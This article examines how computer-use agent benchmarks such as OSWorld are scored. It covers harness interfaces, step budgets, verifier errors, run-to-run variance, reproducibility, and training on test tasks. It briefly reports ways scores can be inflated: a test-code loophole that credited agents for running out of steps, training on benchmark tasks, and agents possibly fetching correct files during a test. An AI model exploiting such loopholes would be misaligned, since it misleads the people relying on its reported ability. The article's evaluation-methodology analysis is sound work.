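| Interface | Design | A click at pixel (864, 129) |
|---|---|---|
| Unified schema | One function for all actions, positions from 0 to 999 | computer_use(action="left_click", coordinate=[450, 120]) |
| Primitive | A separate function for each action, positions in pixels | click(x=864, y=129) |
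| Code as action | A short program that may contain loops, positions in pixels | pyautogui.click(864, 129) |

Each interface works with three output formats. The model can put its request in its API's tool-call field, write it as a line of Python in the reply, or write it as a JSON object. The harness reads the Python line without running it, so the format changes only how the model writes a request.

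A harness can keep the full text of every turn in its history, shorten only the older turns to one-line descriptions, or shorten every turn. It can send one, five or ten screenshots with either of the first two kinds of history but only one with the third, which gives seven combinations. Screenshots also come in two sizes, so there are 3 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 126 harnesses.

For six of the eight models, the action interface made the largest difference. Switching from the unified schema to the primitive interface raised Kimi K3's score by an average of 38.52 points over 18 matched pairs of harnesses and lowered Qwen3.8 Flash Next's by 34.48. The opening example is therefore more extreme than average, but it isn't an isolated case.

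When the harness sent one screenshot, reducing the history to one-line descriptions lowered every model's average by 6.66 to 24.47 points. Going from five screenshots to ten changed the averages by less than two points. Qwen3.8 Flash Next did better with the smaller screenshot size and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash with the larger.

### An attempt that failed before its first click

One of the 55 tasks is to insert an audio file, Baseball.mp3, into a LibreOffice Impress presentation. Under the unified schema, Qwen3.8 Flash Next inserted the file, saved the presentation and earned full marks after 13 decisions. Under the primitive interface, it tried to click with x=[780] and y=[126]. The square brackets turn each number into a one-item list, but this interface accepts only plain whole numbers. The harness repeated the request without an error message, and after three invalid replies it ended the attempt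 with a score of zero, before the model had made any clicks. The model may have carried the brackets over from formats like the unified schema, where a position is a list of two numbers.

Across the 55 tasks, switching to the primitive interface raised the number of attempts that ended in repeated format errors from 2 to 20, and the number that ran out of decisions from 2 to 16. Kimi K3 also had trouble with format errors in other harnesses. Over all 126, they ended 34.38% of its attempts, more than half of them at the first decision.

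These failures reveal little about whether a model can operate a screen. They also depend on how strict the harness is, since a more lenient one that read [780] as 780 would have executed the click. But a developer who connected the model to a harness this strict would run into the same failures.

### Error messages and further training

Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the harness answered each invalid reply with a message describing the error. With these messages, Qwen3.8 Flash Next followed an invalid first reply with a valid one within the three-reply limit 98.70% of the time. On the audio task, it first put both coordinates into x and left out y, corrected this after the message, and completed the task in 41 decisions.

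Fixing a format error didn't always lead to a completed task. Of the attempts in which the model recovered from at least one such error, 54.27% earned full marks and 37.93% earned nothing. The researchers compared scores with and without error messages in only three harnesses, and the messages added 1.46 to 4.40 points. All three use the unified schema, which suits this model, so the gain might be much larger under the primitive interface.

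The other remedy was supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen3.8 27B on about 300,000 recorded decisions, a tenth of them collected across all 126 harnesses and the rest in a single one. Its average score rose from 63.19 to 68.30, and it improved in 95 of the 126 harnesses. But the gap between its best and worst interfaces only narrowed from 25.3 points to 23.3. The training seems to have made the model better at the tasks without making it much less dependent on the interface. The researchers don't report results for a model trained only on the single-harness data, so how much the data from all 126 harnesses contributed is unknown.

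### The Harness Index

An average over harnesses treats a model that always earns half marks like one that succeeds in half the harnesses and fails in the others. Zhao and colleagues propose a Harness Index (HI) that penalises the uneven model. For one task, it is:

HI = 100 − √( Σ (100 − *s*ₕ)² / *H* ), summed over the *H* harnesses

Here *s*ₕ is the model's score in harness *h*. Suppose a model scores 100 in one of two harnesses and 0 in the other. Its shortfalls from a perfect score are 0 and 100, and the mean of their squares is 5,000. The square root of 5,000 is about 71, so the index is about 29. A model that scores 50 in both harnesses falls short by 50 each time and gets an index of 50. Because the shortfalls are squared, one large shortfall lowers the index more than two moderate ones. The researchers calculate the index for each task and then average over the 55 tasks.

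| Model | Worst harness | Average | Best harness | Harness Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.0 | 88.3 | 94.4 | 73.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.3 | 75.6 | 94.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 9.1 | 72.9 | 92.4 | 52.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 10.9 | 68.0 | 90.7 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 24.4 | 62.9 | 88.9 | 43.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.8 | 58.3 | 95.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 1.8 | 24.6 | 81.6 | 14.5 |
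| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 56.0 | 12.3 |

The range from worst to best is more informative than the index, which ranks these eight models in the same order as the plain average. The index adds little because, when a task can only score 0 or 100, it depends on the average alone. If the model succeeds in a share *p* of the harnesses, the index for that task is 100 − 100√(1 − *p*), so success in three quarters of the harnesses always gives 50.

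The index also can't separate dependence on the harness from luck. A model that succeeded at random half the time, whatever the harness, would get about 29. Repeating the whole experiment for two models changed their indices by less than three points. This shows that the index is stable, but it doesn't rule out luck, which lowers the index by a similar amount each time.

### What this leaves unknown about specialised models

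All eight models are general-purpose. Developers often train specialised models in one format, with a fixed list of actions and one way of writing coordinates. Such a model might score very well in its own harness, but its score might fall even more than Kimi K3's did in an unfamiliar one. If so, a comparison in a shared harness would partly measure which family had been trained on that format.

The closest evidence comes from the fine-tuned Qwen3.8 27B, and it suggests the opposite. The model improved in most harnesses, even though nine tenths of its training data came from one. But it began as a capable general model, and its data included examples from every harness in the test. A specialised model such as UI-TARS-2 or EvoCUA may have had much longer training in a single format. Testing a few such models in the same 126 harnesses would settle the question.

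### How the step budget changes the gap

Even with the same interface, the number of decisions a tester allows can change the result. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard lists several models at three budgets:

| Model | Class | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Specialised | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
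| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | Specialised | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| o3 | General | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads OpenCUA-72B by 3.9 points with a limit of 15 steps, by 13.2 with 50, and by 17.9 with 100. Depending on the step limit, a paper could accurately report either a close result or a clear lead for the general-purpose model.

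In the other two pairs, the general-purpose model also gains more from extra steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes from slightly behind OpenCUA-32B to slightly ahead, though differences this small could be due to chance. UI-TARS-1.5-7B leads o3 by 15.4 points at 15 steps and by 4.4 at 100.

Both families have exceptions to this pattern. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained almost nothing from a larger step budget, as the comparison with OpenCUA showed. The GUI-trained Qwen-UI-Agent improved from 82.1% to 85.5% on the phone benchmark MobileWorld when its budget rose from 50 steps to 100, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. Extra steps help a model that can still make progress late in an attempt, for instance by undoing a mistake.

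No single budget is correct, so reporting scores at several, as this leaderboard does for some models, is more useful than choosing one. A small budget favours agents that take a direct route, which matters to a user who pays for every model call, while a large one shows whether an agent eventually completes the task.

### More than one click per step

An agent that batches actions, issuing several in one decision, gets more done within the same step budget. In one attempt, Qwen-UI-Agent filled in an email and opened the attachment window with a single batch of 21 actions. An agent limited to one action per decision would have used up a 15-step budget before finishing the same sequence. On OSWorld-Verified, 39.6% of Qwen-UI-Agent's actions came in batches averaging 3.1 actions.

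In the MAI-UI team's results on OSWorld 2.0, the three agents that batched their actions (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen-UI-Agent) earned partial scores of 40.0% to 54.8%, while the three limited to single actions (MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.7 Plus) earned 21.5% to 22.3%. The models also differ in ability, so batching can't explain the whole gap. But harnesses may explain part of it, since changes to the harness alone raised scores on this benchmark by about 20 points on average in the OpenGCUA experiment.

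Access to a command line can save even more steps, because one typed command can replace dozens of clicks. Qwen-UI-Agent issued 40.7% of its OSWorld-Verified actions through the command line and used it in 92.0% of the tasks. In one task that involved choosing among many photographs, it wrote a script to put them all on one sheet, then looked at the sheet instead of opening each file.

This makes Qwen-UI-Agent's score harder to compare with those of its baselines. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists Qwen-UI-Agent at 79.5%, MiniMax M3 at 75.2%, Qwen 3.7 Plus at 73.3% and Kimi K2.6 at 73.1%. According to Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, the three baselines earned those scores without issuing code. A command line could add more than the four to six points by which Qwen-UI-Agent leads. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to combine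 clicks with commands. It scored 16.8 points higher on OSWorld with both than with the screen alone, and took 57% fewer steps. That model had learned to rely on commands, so the gain for another model might be smaller.

The accessibility tree seems to matter less for recent agents. AutoGLM-OS-9B, a specialised model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, completed 47.3% of the tasks in 50 steps using the tree and code. A version from a month later, using code but no tree, completed 48.0%, though it may also have had more training. In 15 steps, both versions completed more than 46%, compared with 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because code let them do more per step.

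A harness can also raise its score by attempting each task several times and choosing among the results. With Claude Opus 4.5, using ten attempts raised Agent S3's score from 66.0% to 72.6%. The leaderboard has columns for the accessibility tree, code and multiple attempts, so readers can filter out entries that use any of these, but it has no column for batching.

### The same tasks by screen and by command line

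Comparisons of screen-based agents with command-line agents usually also vary the tasks or how the results are checked. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving both kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with identical goals, starting states and verifiers. In the prompts, the researchers limited the GUI agents to the screen and the command-line (CLI) agents to "skills", which are ready-made commands for each application. They also told the CLI agents not to edit the output files directly.

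| Model | Screen | Command-line skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with repaired skills | Not applicable | 69.3% |

Three models ran on the test both with the screen and with only a command line, and all of them did about twice as well with the screen. Adding a command line did help Qwen-UI-Agent and the *CUA-Universe* model, but those agents kept the screen and could choose between the two. The CLI agents here had no screen to fall back on when a skill was missing.

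Missing skills were common. The original set could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual conditions the verifiers checked. The researchers had GPT-5.5 repair the skills using the verifiers' code as a guide, and its success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper bound, since nobody setting up an agent for real work would have that code. Even with the repaired skills, the CLI agent completed 41.7% of the spreadsheet tasks, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.4 using the screen.

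Two tasks show why neither channel is always better. One was to draw a four-page diagram with labelled boxes and connecting lines. Every CLI agent succeeded by creating the pages and shapes directly, while the GUI agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. The other was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in the sound editor Audacity. Every GUI agent added them through the menus, but the CLI agents failed because the available skills didn't reliably save the labels in the project.

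Results with fewer restrictions also vary with the tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 67.2% of 343 tasks suited to the command line when it could write its own scripts as well as use skills. That was still less than the GUI agents completed, but the model took 141 seconds per task instead of the 622 it needed with the screen. On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that three command-line agents all beat three GUI agents on 45 tasks chosen to favour the command line. The value of a command line thus depends on which commands the harness provides and whether it also gives the agent the screen.

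### One harness for all, or each model's own?

A tester who wants to compare models fairly can run them all in one harness or run each in the harness its developer designed. A common harness helps a company that has already built its software choose which model to plug in. It also prevents one model from getting a command line or ten attempts when the others don't.

The choice of harness often has little effect on coding agents' scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that it explained 0.3% of the variation in whether agents solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. Kimi K3 lost 55 points when its screen interface changed, but its scores differed by only 1.7 points between the two coding harnesses where the researchers found a significant difference. However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 9.5-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 between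 two harnesses on an earlier coding test.

In computer-use tests, giving two models the same settings can heavily favour one of them. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without written-out reasoning before each action. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B beat GPT-5.5 on OSWorld by 59.2% to 48.1%. With reasoning on, at medium effort for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 won by 71.1% to 44.5%. Either comparison could be called controlled because both models had the same setting, but turning reasoning on handicaps Qwen and turning it off handicaps GPT-5.5.

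Testing each model in its own harness measures how much it can do when set up as its developer intended. This is useful to a buyer choosing between complete products, and fairer to a specialised model that works with only one format. In the *CUA-Lite* tests, specialised models kept their three to five latest screenshots, as their developers intended, while the Claude and GPT models kept all of theirs.

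The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Among the eight models in the Harness Tax study, Kimi K3 scores highest when each model uses its best harness, but ranks sixth when scores are averaged across harnesses. Picking the best of 126 harnesses after seeing the results inflates every model's score, because some of the highest scores are partly due to luck. It would be fairer to choose each model's harness on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

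A model's "own harness" isn't always easy to reproduce either. Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, but never more than 56.0% in any of the 126 harnesses. The tasks and step budgets differed, but perhaps also none of the 126 suited the model as well as its developer's set-up. In two rounds of *CUA-Lite* tests on the same 332 OSWorld tasks, EvoCUA-8B scored 35.6% and 42.8%, both times in the harness built for it.

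Comparisons of the two families are probably most useful when each model uses the action format, coordinate scale and history that suit it, because an unfamiliar format can hide what a model can do. The step budget, the number of attempts and access to code or the accessibility tree should be the same for all models, because these let an agent do more regardless of its training. The *CUA-Lite* tests on OSWorld come close to this design, since each model has its own harness and none has a command line.

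Comparing a GUI-trained model with its own base model can overstate the benefit of training if both run in the trained model's harness, where the base model may fail only because it doesn't know the format. Running both models in both harnesses would show how much of the gain remains when the base model can use a format it knows.

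## How far can the scores themselves be trusted?

Even when both models run in suitable harnesses, comparing their scores can be misleading. The verifier may have rejected correct work, one agent may have scored higher by chance, a published score may depend on undisclosed settings, or one model may have been trained on the test tasks.

### Errors by the verifier

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and the rest from four tests of web agents. Two AI models from different companies judged every attempt from its actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models had disagreed.

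The reviewers concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the attempts, the agent had completed the task but the verifier rejected the result, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. For OSWorld, the rate was 17.5% (ten of 57), with eight rejected solutions and two attempts at broken tasks. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. These rates are rough because the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 attempts that all four reviewed, individual reviewers called between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong.

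Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit can't show how often verifiers accept bad work. Epoch AI examined all of OSWorld's tasks and judged that about 10% had serious errors, which let some bad work pass and made some good work fail. In one task, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet displayed at 260%, and the script accepts any lower zoom level, even 10%. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the script requires noon on both days, which the instruction doesn't mention.

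*ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a more consequential way to earn undeserved points. Some earlier test code, for which the paper cites the UI-TARS work, replaced an agent's last action with FAIL when the agent ran out of steps. FAIL is the correct answer to OSWorld's 30 deliberately impossible tasks, so an agent could earn up to 8% of the total by using up its steps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 23.5% under the usual rules and 18.2% when Lu and colleagues prohibited the replacement.

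Neither Dong and colleagues nor Epoch AI gives separate error rates for general-purpose and specialised models. If the same share of every agent's recorded failures were really successes, correcting the scores would leave the ranking unchanged but narrow the gaps. At the 14% rate found for OSWorld (eight of 57 failures), an agent that scored 50% should have scored 57%, and one that scored 80% should have scored 82.8%, so a 30-point gap should be about 26 points.

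The errors may favour some specialised models. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the scripts check. GPT-5, running in Agent S3, rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, Kimi K2.5 from 50.8% to 55.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.1%. These general-purpose models had lost points because they couldn't know the unstated requirements. A model trained with OSWorld's own scripts as the reward could learn those requirements, such as a noon pick-up time for rental cars. The experiment didn't include specialised models, so the size of any such advantage is unknown.

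Static tests also have flawed labels. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) reports that the phone dataset *AndroidControl* accepts only one action per step and contains vague tasks and labels that contradict the screen. A model fine-tuned on recordings from the same dataset may learn its labelling patterns, which an out-of-the-box model has had less chance to do.

Verifier errors matter more as scores rise. Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which means it fails about 50 tasks. Epoch AI's estimate implies that about 36 tasks in the benchmark are seriously faulty. Some of these are too lenient, so they don't all count against the model, but a model could gain a few more points by guessing the verification scripts' requirements better.

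### Chance

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks someone might give an agent. If an agent would complete a share *p* of all such tasks, its score on *n* of them will typically miss *p* by about one standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The phone benchmark MobileWorld has 117 tasks that agents complete through the screen alone. *Trace2World* (2026) lists the specialised Qwen-UI-Agent at 82.1%, ByteDance's general-purpose Seed 2.1 Pro at 73.2% and the specialised GUI-Owl-1.5-32B at 43.9%. For the top two, the calculation is:

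- Qwen-UI-Agent: √(0.821 × 0.179 / 117) = 3.5 points
- Seed 2.1 Pro: √(0.732 × 0.268 / 117) = 4.1 points
- the difference between them: √(3.5² + 4.1²) = 5.4 points

The 8.9-point gap is only 1.6 standard errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +20 points, so these scores alone don't establish that Qwen-UI-Agent is better. Qwen-UI-Agent's lead over GUI-Owl is 38.2 points, with a standard error of 5.8 points. That lead is 6.6 standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain.

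This calculation treats the two agents' results as independent, which wastes information. Both agents attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired test looks only at the tasks on which they differ. In McNemar's test, *b* is the number of tasks that only agent A completed and *c* the number that only agent B completed:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

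If the agents were equally good, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose A completes 96 of the 117 tasks and B completes 86, close to the scores above. If A alone completed 25 tasks and B alone completed 15, χ² is 100/40 = 2.5, and A's lead could easily be luck. If A alone completed 14 and B alone completed 4, χ² is 100/18 = 5.6, which is good evidence that A is better. The totals are the same in both cases, so a reader needs each agent's result on every task to run the test.

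Scores also vary between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran six agents three times each on OSWorld:

| Agent | Family | Average run | Succeeded in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5, Agent S3 set-up | General | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | General | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Agent S3 set-up | General | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 25.3% | 15.2% |
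| OpenCUA | Specialised | 22.6% | 12.5% |

Claude succeeded three times in a row on 61.2% of the tasks. If every task were equally hard for it, that figure would have been only 35% (0.702³). It is higher because Claude's successes fall mostly on the same tasks. Such differences in difficulty make paired tests more sensitive.

The two specialised models repeated a smaller share of their successes than the general ones did. OpenCUA's rate for three successes was 55% of its average score, compared with 87% for Claude. But consistency falls steadily as average scores fall across the table, and the figure for Qwen3-VL-8B, the weakest general model, was only 67%. Low ability may therefore explain the difference just as well as GUI training does.

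Most leaderboard entries don't show how much scores vary between runs. In Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results, 55 of the 68 entries for single models without code or the accessibility tree come from one run. The table gives their standard deviation as 0.0 only because there was no second run to compare. All 13 entries with repeated runs are for specialised models, so the table has no information about this variation for general models without a framework.

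*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that a tester needs about 15.7 × *s*² / *d*² runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. With *s* at 1.5 points, the median in its experiments, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Agent S3 with GPT-5 also had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs on OSWorld, so these numbers are a reasonable guide for computer use.

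Coding tests have the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Papers that compare systems commonly report gains of two or three points, which are within that variation.

Repeating runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited set of tasks. For Agent S3's 62.6% on 361 tasks, the formula at the start gives a standard error of 2.5 points, larger than the 1.5-point variation between runs. Ten runs show accurately how well the agent does on those 361 tasks, but it might score higher or lower on a different 361.

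The MobileWorld scores may already include repeated runs. No whole number of tasks out of 117 gives 73.2% or 43.9%, so those two figures are probably averages. If they are, the 5.4-point standard error is somewhat too large, but calculating by how much would require the developers' run-by-run results.

### Published scores that others can't reproduce

ClawGUI-Eval, the testing part of the ClawGUI project, is an attempt to reproduce published results with every setting fixed and disclosed. It covers six static benchmarks and more than 11 models. Tang and colleagues report that they reproduced 46 of 48 published scores, or 95.8%. They count a score as reproduced if their result is higher or at most two points lower.

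Both failures to reproduce a published score were on the grounding test ScreenSpot-Pro. The general-purpose Qwen3-VL-2B scored 43.9% against a published 48.5%, and the specialised UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 42.1% against a published 49.6%. The developers had not disclosed their test settings for either model. Tang and colleagues suspect that differences in prompts or image sizes explain the gaps, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

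The rule for success is generous because it accepts any higher score. In three of the cases it counts as successes, Tang and colleagues scored over two points above the published result, including 75.1% instead of 72.7% for Gemini 3 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro. If the rule also rejected scores that were too high, 43 of 48 results, or 90%, would count as successes. For Gemini, they also had to use a two-stage method that first crops the screenshot and then locates the target, so even a successful reproduction can depend on finding the right procedure.

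This supports trusting published grounding scores, at least for specialised models, which account for 43 of the 48 results. It is weaker evidence about general models, which account for only five, and no evidence about live tests, where an agent makes dozens of decisions and the starting conditions can vary.

For live tests, the closest check is to compare developers' own scores with those verified by the OSWorld team. Xu and colleagues reported 56.5% for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, and the verified score is 55.4%. DART-GUI-7B, a specialised model from three Chinese research groups, scored 42.1% in its developers' test and 40.5% in the verified one, both with 30 steps. Chance would often produce differences of 1.1 and 1.6 points, so they aren't evidence of inflated reporting. But choosing the best of several runs could also produce them. If the standard deviation between runs were 1.5 points, the best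 of five would on average be 1.7 points above the agent's true mean.

Sampling settings can greatly change the gap between two models' scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, and made the model's calculations repeatable. With ordinary sampling, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B led the GUI-trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B by 7.6 points (32.9% to 25.3%). With the randomness removed, the lead shrank to 0.3 points (29.3% to 29.0%). If a paper omitted the temperature, readers couldn't explain the difference.

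Papers can at least show where each score came from. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* distinguishes leaderboard scores from those its researchers reproduced, and gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs. Many comparison tables mix copied and newly measured scores, with no more than a small symbol to tell them apart.

### Training on the test

The clearest cases of overlap between training and test tasks are specialised models trained on OSWorld tasks. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-turn RL for GUI Agents*, made DART-GUI-7B by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 203 OSWorld tasks, more than half of the benchmark, using OSWorld's scripts to supply the reward. They reported a rise from 27.5% to 42.1% on OSWorld-Verified. The 42.1% score combines tasks the model had trained on with tasks it hadn't, so it isn't an estimate of performance on new tasks.

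Lu and colleagues also trained on OSWorld, but they ran an experiment that separates the two. They began with 128 tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B had completed at least once in 16 attempts. They trained it on 32 of these and held back the other 96. One version used plain GRPO. The other used ARPO, which also stores successful attempts and reuses one when every new attempt at a task fails. Converted into whole tasks, the results were:

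| Tasks | Before training | After GRPO | After ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 used in training | 14 (43.8%) | 22 (68.8%) | 26 (81.3%) |
| 96 held back | 53 (55.2%) | 50 (52.1%) | 54 (56.3%) |

After ARPO training, the agent solved 12 more of the 32 tasks it had practised and one more of the 96 it hadn't. A score that included the practised tasks would have made the agent look much more capable. Training on only 32 tasks is an extreme case, though. Thousands of varied tasks should teach more general skills, and UI-Mate's gain on Windows suggests that they can.

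Developers can avoid direct overlap with a benchmark's tasks by generating their own, as ByteDance did for the reinforcement learning described in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*. But the new tasks may still use the benchmark's applications and virtual machines. Familiarity with that environment may partly explain why ScaleCUA improved so much more on OSWorld-Verified than on Windows.

The same question applies to phone models. Tang and colleagues trained ClawGUI-2B on emulators launched through MobileWorld and tested it on MobileWorld. It completed 20 of the 117 tasks, while the model they started from completed 13. They credit the whole gain to their training system, but familiarity with the environment could have contributed, and the seven-task difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

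Much less is known about what general-purpose models were trained on. OSWorld's tasks and scripts have been public since 2024, and developers seldom disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check whether it includes them. Epoch AI rates the contamination risk as medium. It adds that an agent with internet access could download part of the correct final file during a test, though it knows of no case of this. Uneven disclosure makes specialised models look worse than they may deserve. DART-GUI's developers stated which benchmark they trained on, but the lack of such a statement about a proprietary model doesn't show that its training data was free of benchmark tasks.

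Altered tests can give some evidence about memorisation without access to the training data. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to OSWorld's screens and combined two runs on the altered screens with one on the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 55.7% of the tasks, down from 61.2% when all three runs used the original screens. GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, and Kimi K2.5 barely changed. An agent that replayed memorised clicks would probably have done much worse, as the replay script did on D'Oro and colleagues' phone benchmark. However, the instructions and correct answers stayed the same, so a model could still have learned what particular tasks require.

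Changing the application is a harder test. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents, both general-purpose and GUI-trained, the same phone tasks in AndroidWorld's original apps and in new ones. Every agent did worse in the new apps. Among the 11 agents without a separate grounding model, the average score fell from 38.7% to 27.3%. On tasks taken from AndroidWorld, the general-purpose GPT-5.1 and the specialised MAI-UI-8B each lost between 13 and 19 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 29.

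Memorised tasks probably don't explain most of this drop. Tran and colleagues also wrote new tasks, which no model could have practised, and the average score for all 13 agents fell by 13.8 points on those and by 13.3 on the AndroidWorld tasks. Familiarity with the original apps fits the results better. The new apps being harder to use would also fit, and this is possible because people confirmed only that the tasks could be done in them. The results give no reason to treat the drop as a weakness of specialised models alone.

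### What a paper should report for its baselines

- **Versions.** The exact model and benchmark versions, the number of tasks and any exclusions.
- **Origin of each score.** Whether the researchers measured it themselves or copied it from a developer or a leaderboard.
- **Settings.** The prompt, screenshot size, temperature, history, step budget and access to code, and what the harness does when the steps run out.
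- **Runs.** The number of runs, the standard deviation between them and the result for each task, so that readers can make paired comparisons.
- **Training overlap.** Any use of the benchmark's tasks, scripts, applications or environment in training, with separate scores for practised and held-out tasks. For a closed model, "unknown" is an acceptable entry.
- **Verifier checks.** A hand check of some passes and failures from each family. The records should include screenshots, because without them Dong and colleagues' two AI judges found only 8 and 6 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14 and 10.
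- **The route taken.** The number of steps, detours and repeated actions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, found a detour or a loop in 51% of successful phone attempts, which a success rate alone would hide.

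## How do the two families compare on desktop computers?

In July 2025, the best general-purpose model led the best specialised one by nine points on OSWorld-Verified. By August 2026, the two families were roughly level on that benchmark, and specialised models scored far above general ones of the same size. These results don't transfer reliably to other desktop tests, where some models with high OSWorld scores do badly.

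### OSWorld-Verified since July 2025

The table gives each family's best single-model score at four dates, excluding entries that used the accessibility tree or code. The scores come from Yutori's copy of the official workbook. Xie and colleagues state that their team ran the official tests itself, with the same settings for every model. The copy appears accurate where it can be checked against another source. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the official board for Claude Opus 5's score of 83.4%, and the copy has the same figure.

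| Date | Best general-purpose model | Score | Best specialised model | Score | General lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% | 9.1 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | DeepMiner-Mano-72B | 53.9% | 9.0 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | −7.3 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 5.6 |

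All these runs had a limit of 100 steps except Claude Sonnet 4's, which had 50.

Holo3, a small model from H Company, had the highest score of any single model on the leaderboard from April until July 2026, partly because the leaderboard has no entry for Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 without a framework. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reported a score of 83.5% for Opus 4.8 in June, so Holo3 was actually ahead only briefly, if at all. Fable 5's later lead over Holo3 is about two standard errors, which is only borderline evidence of a difference.

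A second specialised model has since scored about the same as Fable 5. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its model, also called Qwen-CUA, scored 86.2% using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, with the same 100-step limit. The 0.2-point difference from Fable 5 amounts to less than one task. Qwen-CUA's developers tested it themselves, while the OSWorld team tested Fable 5, but developers' scores have usually been close to official ones.

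Newer general-purpose models may have moved ahead again. In the *cua-speedrun* tests of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored between 90.8% and 91.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash also reached 91.6%. Those tests used 50 selected OSWorld tasks and gave partial credit, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table above. Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6% on the same 50 tasks, about four points above its official result. The three open-weight models tested were all general-purpose, so there is little evidence of how the best specialised models would have done.

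### Models of similar size

Comparing only the best model in each family hides large differences in size. The next table lists OSWorld-Verified scores by number of parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the third column gives the number used.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Family | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 397 billion | 17 billion | Specialised | 86.2% |
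| Holo3-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | Specialised | 80.4% |
| CUA-Master-27B | 27 billion | All | Specialised | 80.2% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 27 billion | All | Specialised | 79.5% |
| UI-Mate-27B | 27 billion | All | Specialised | 77.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | General | 75.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | General | 73.1% |
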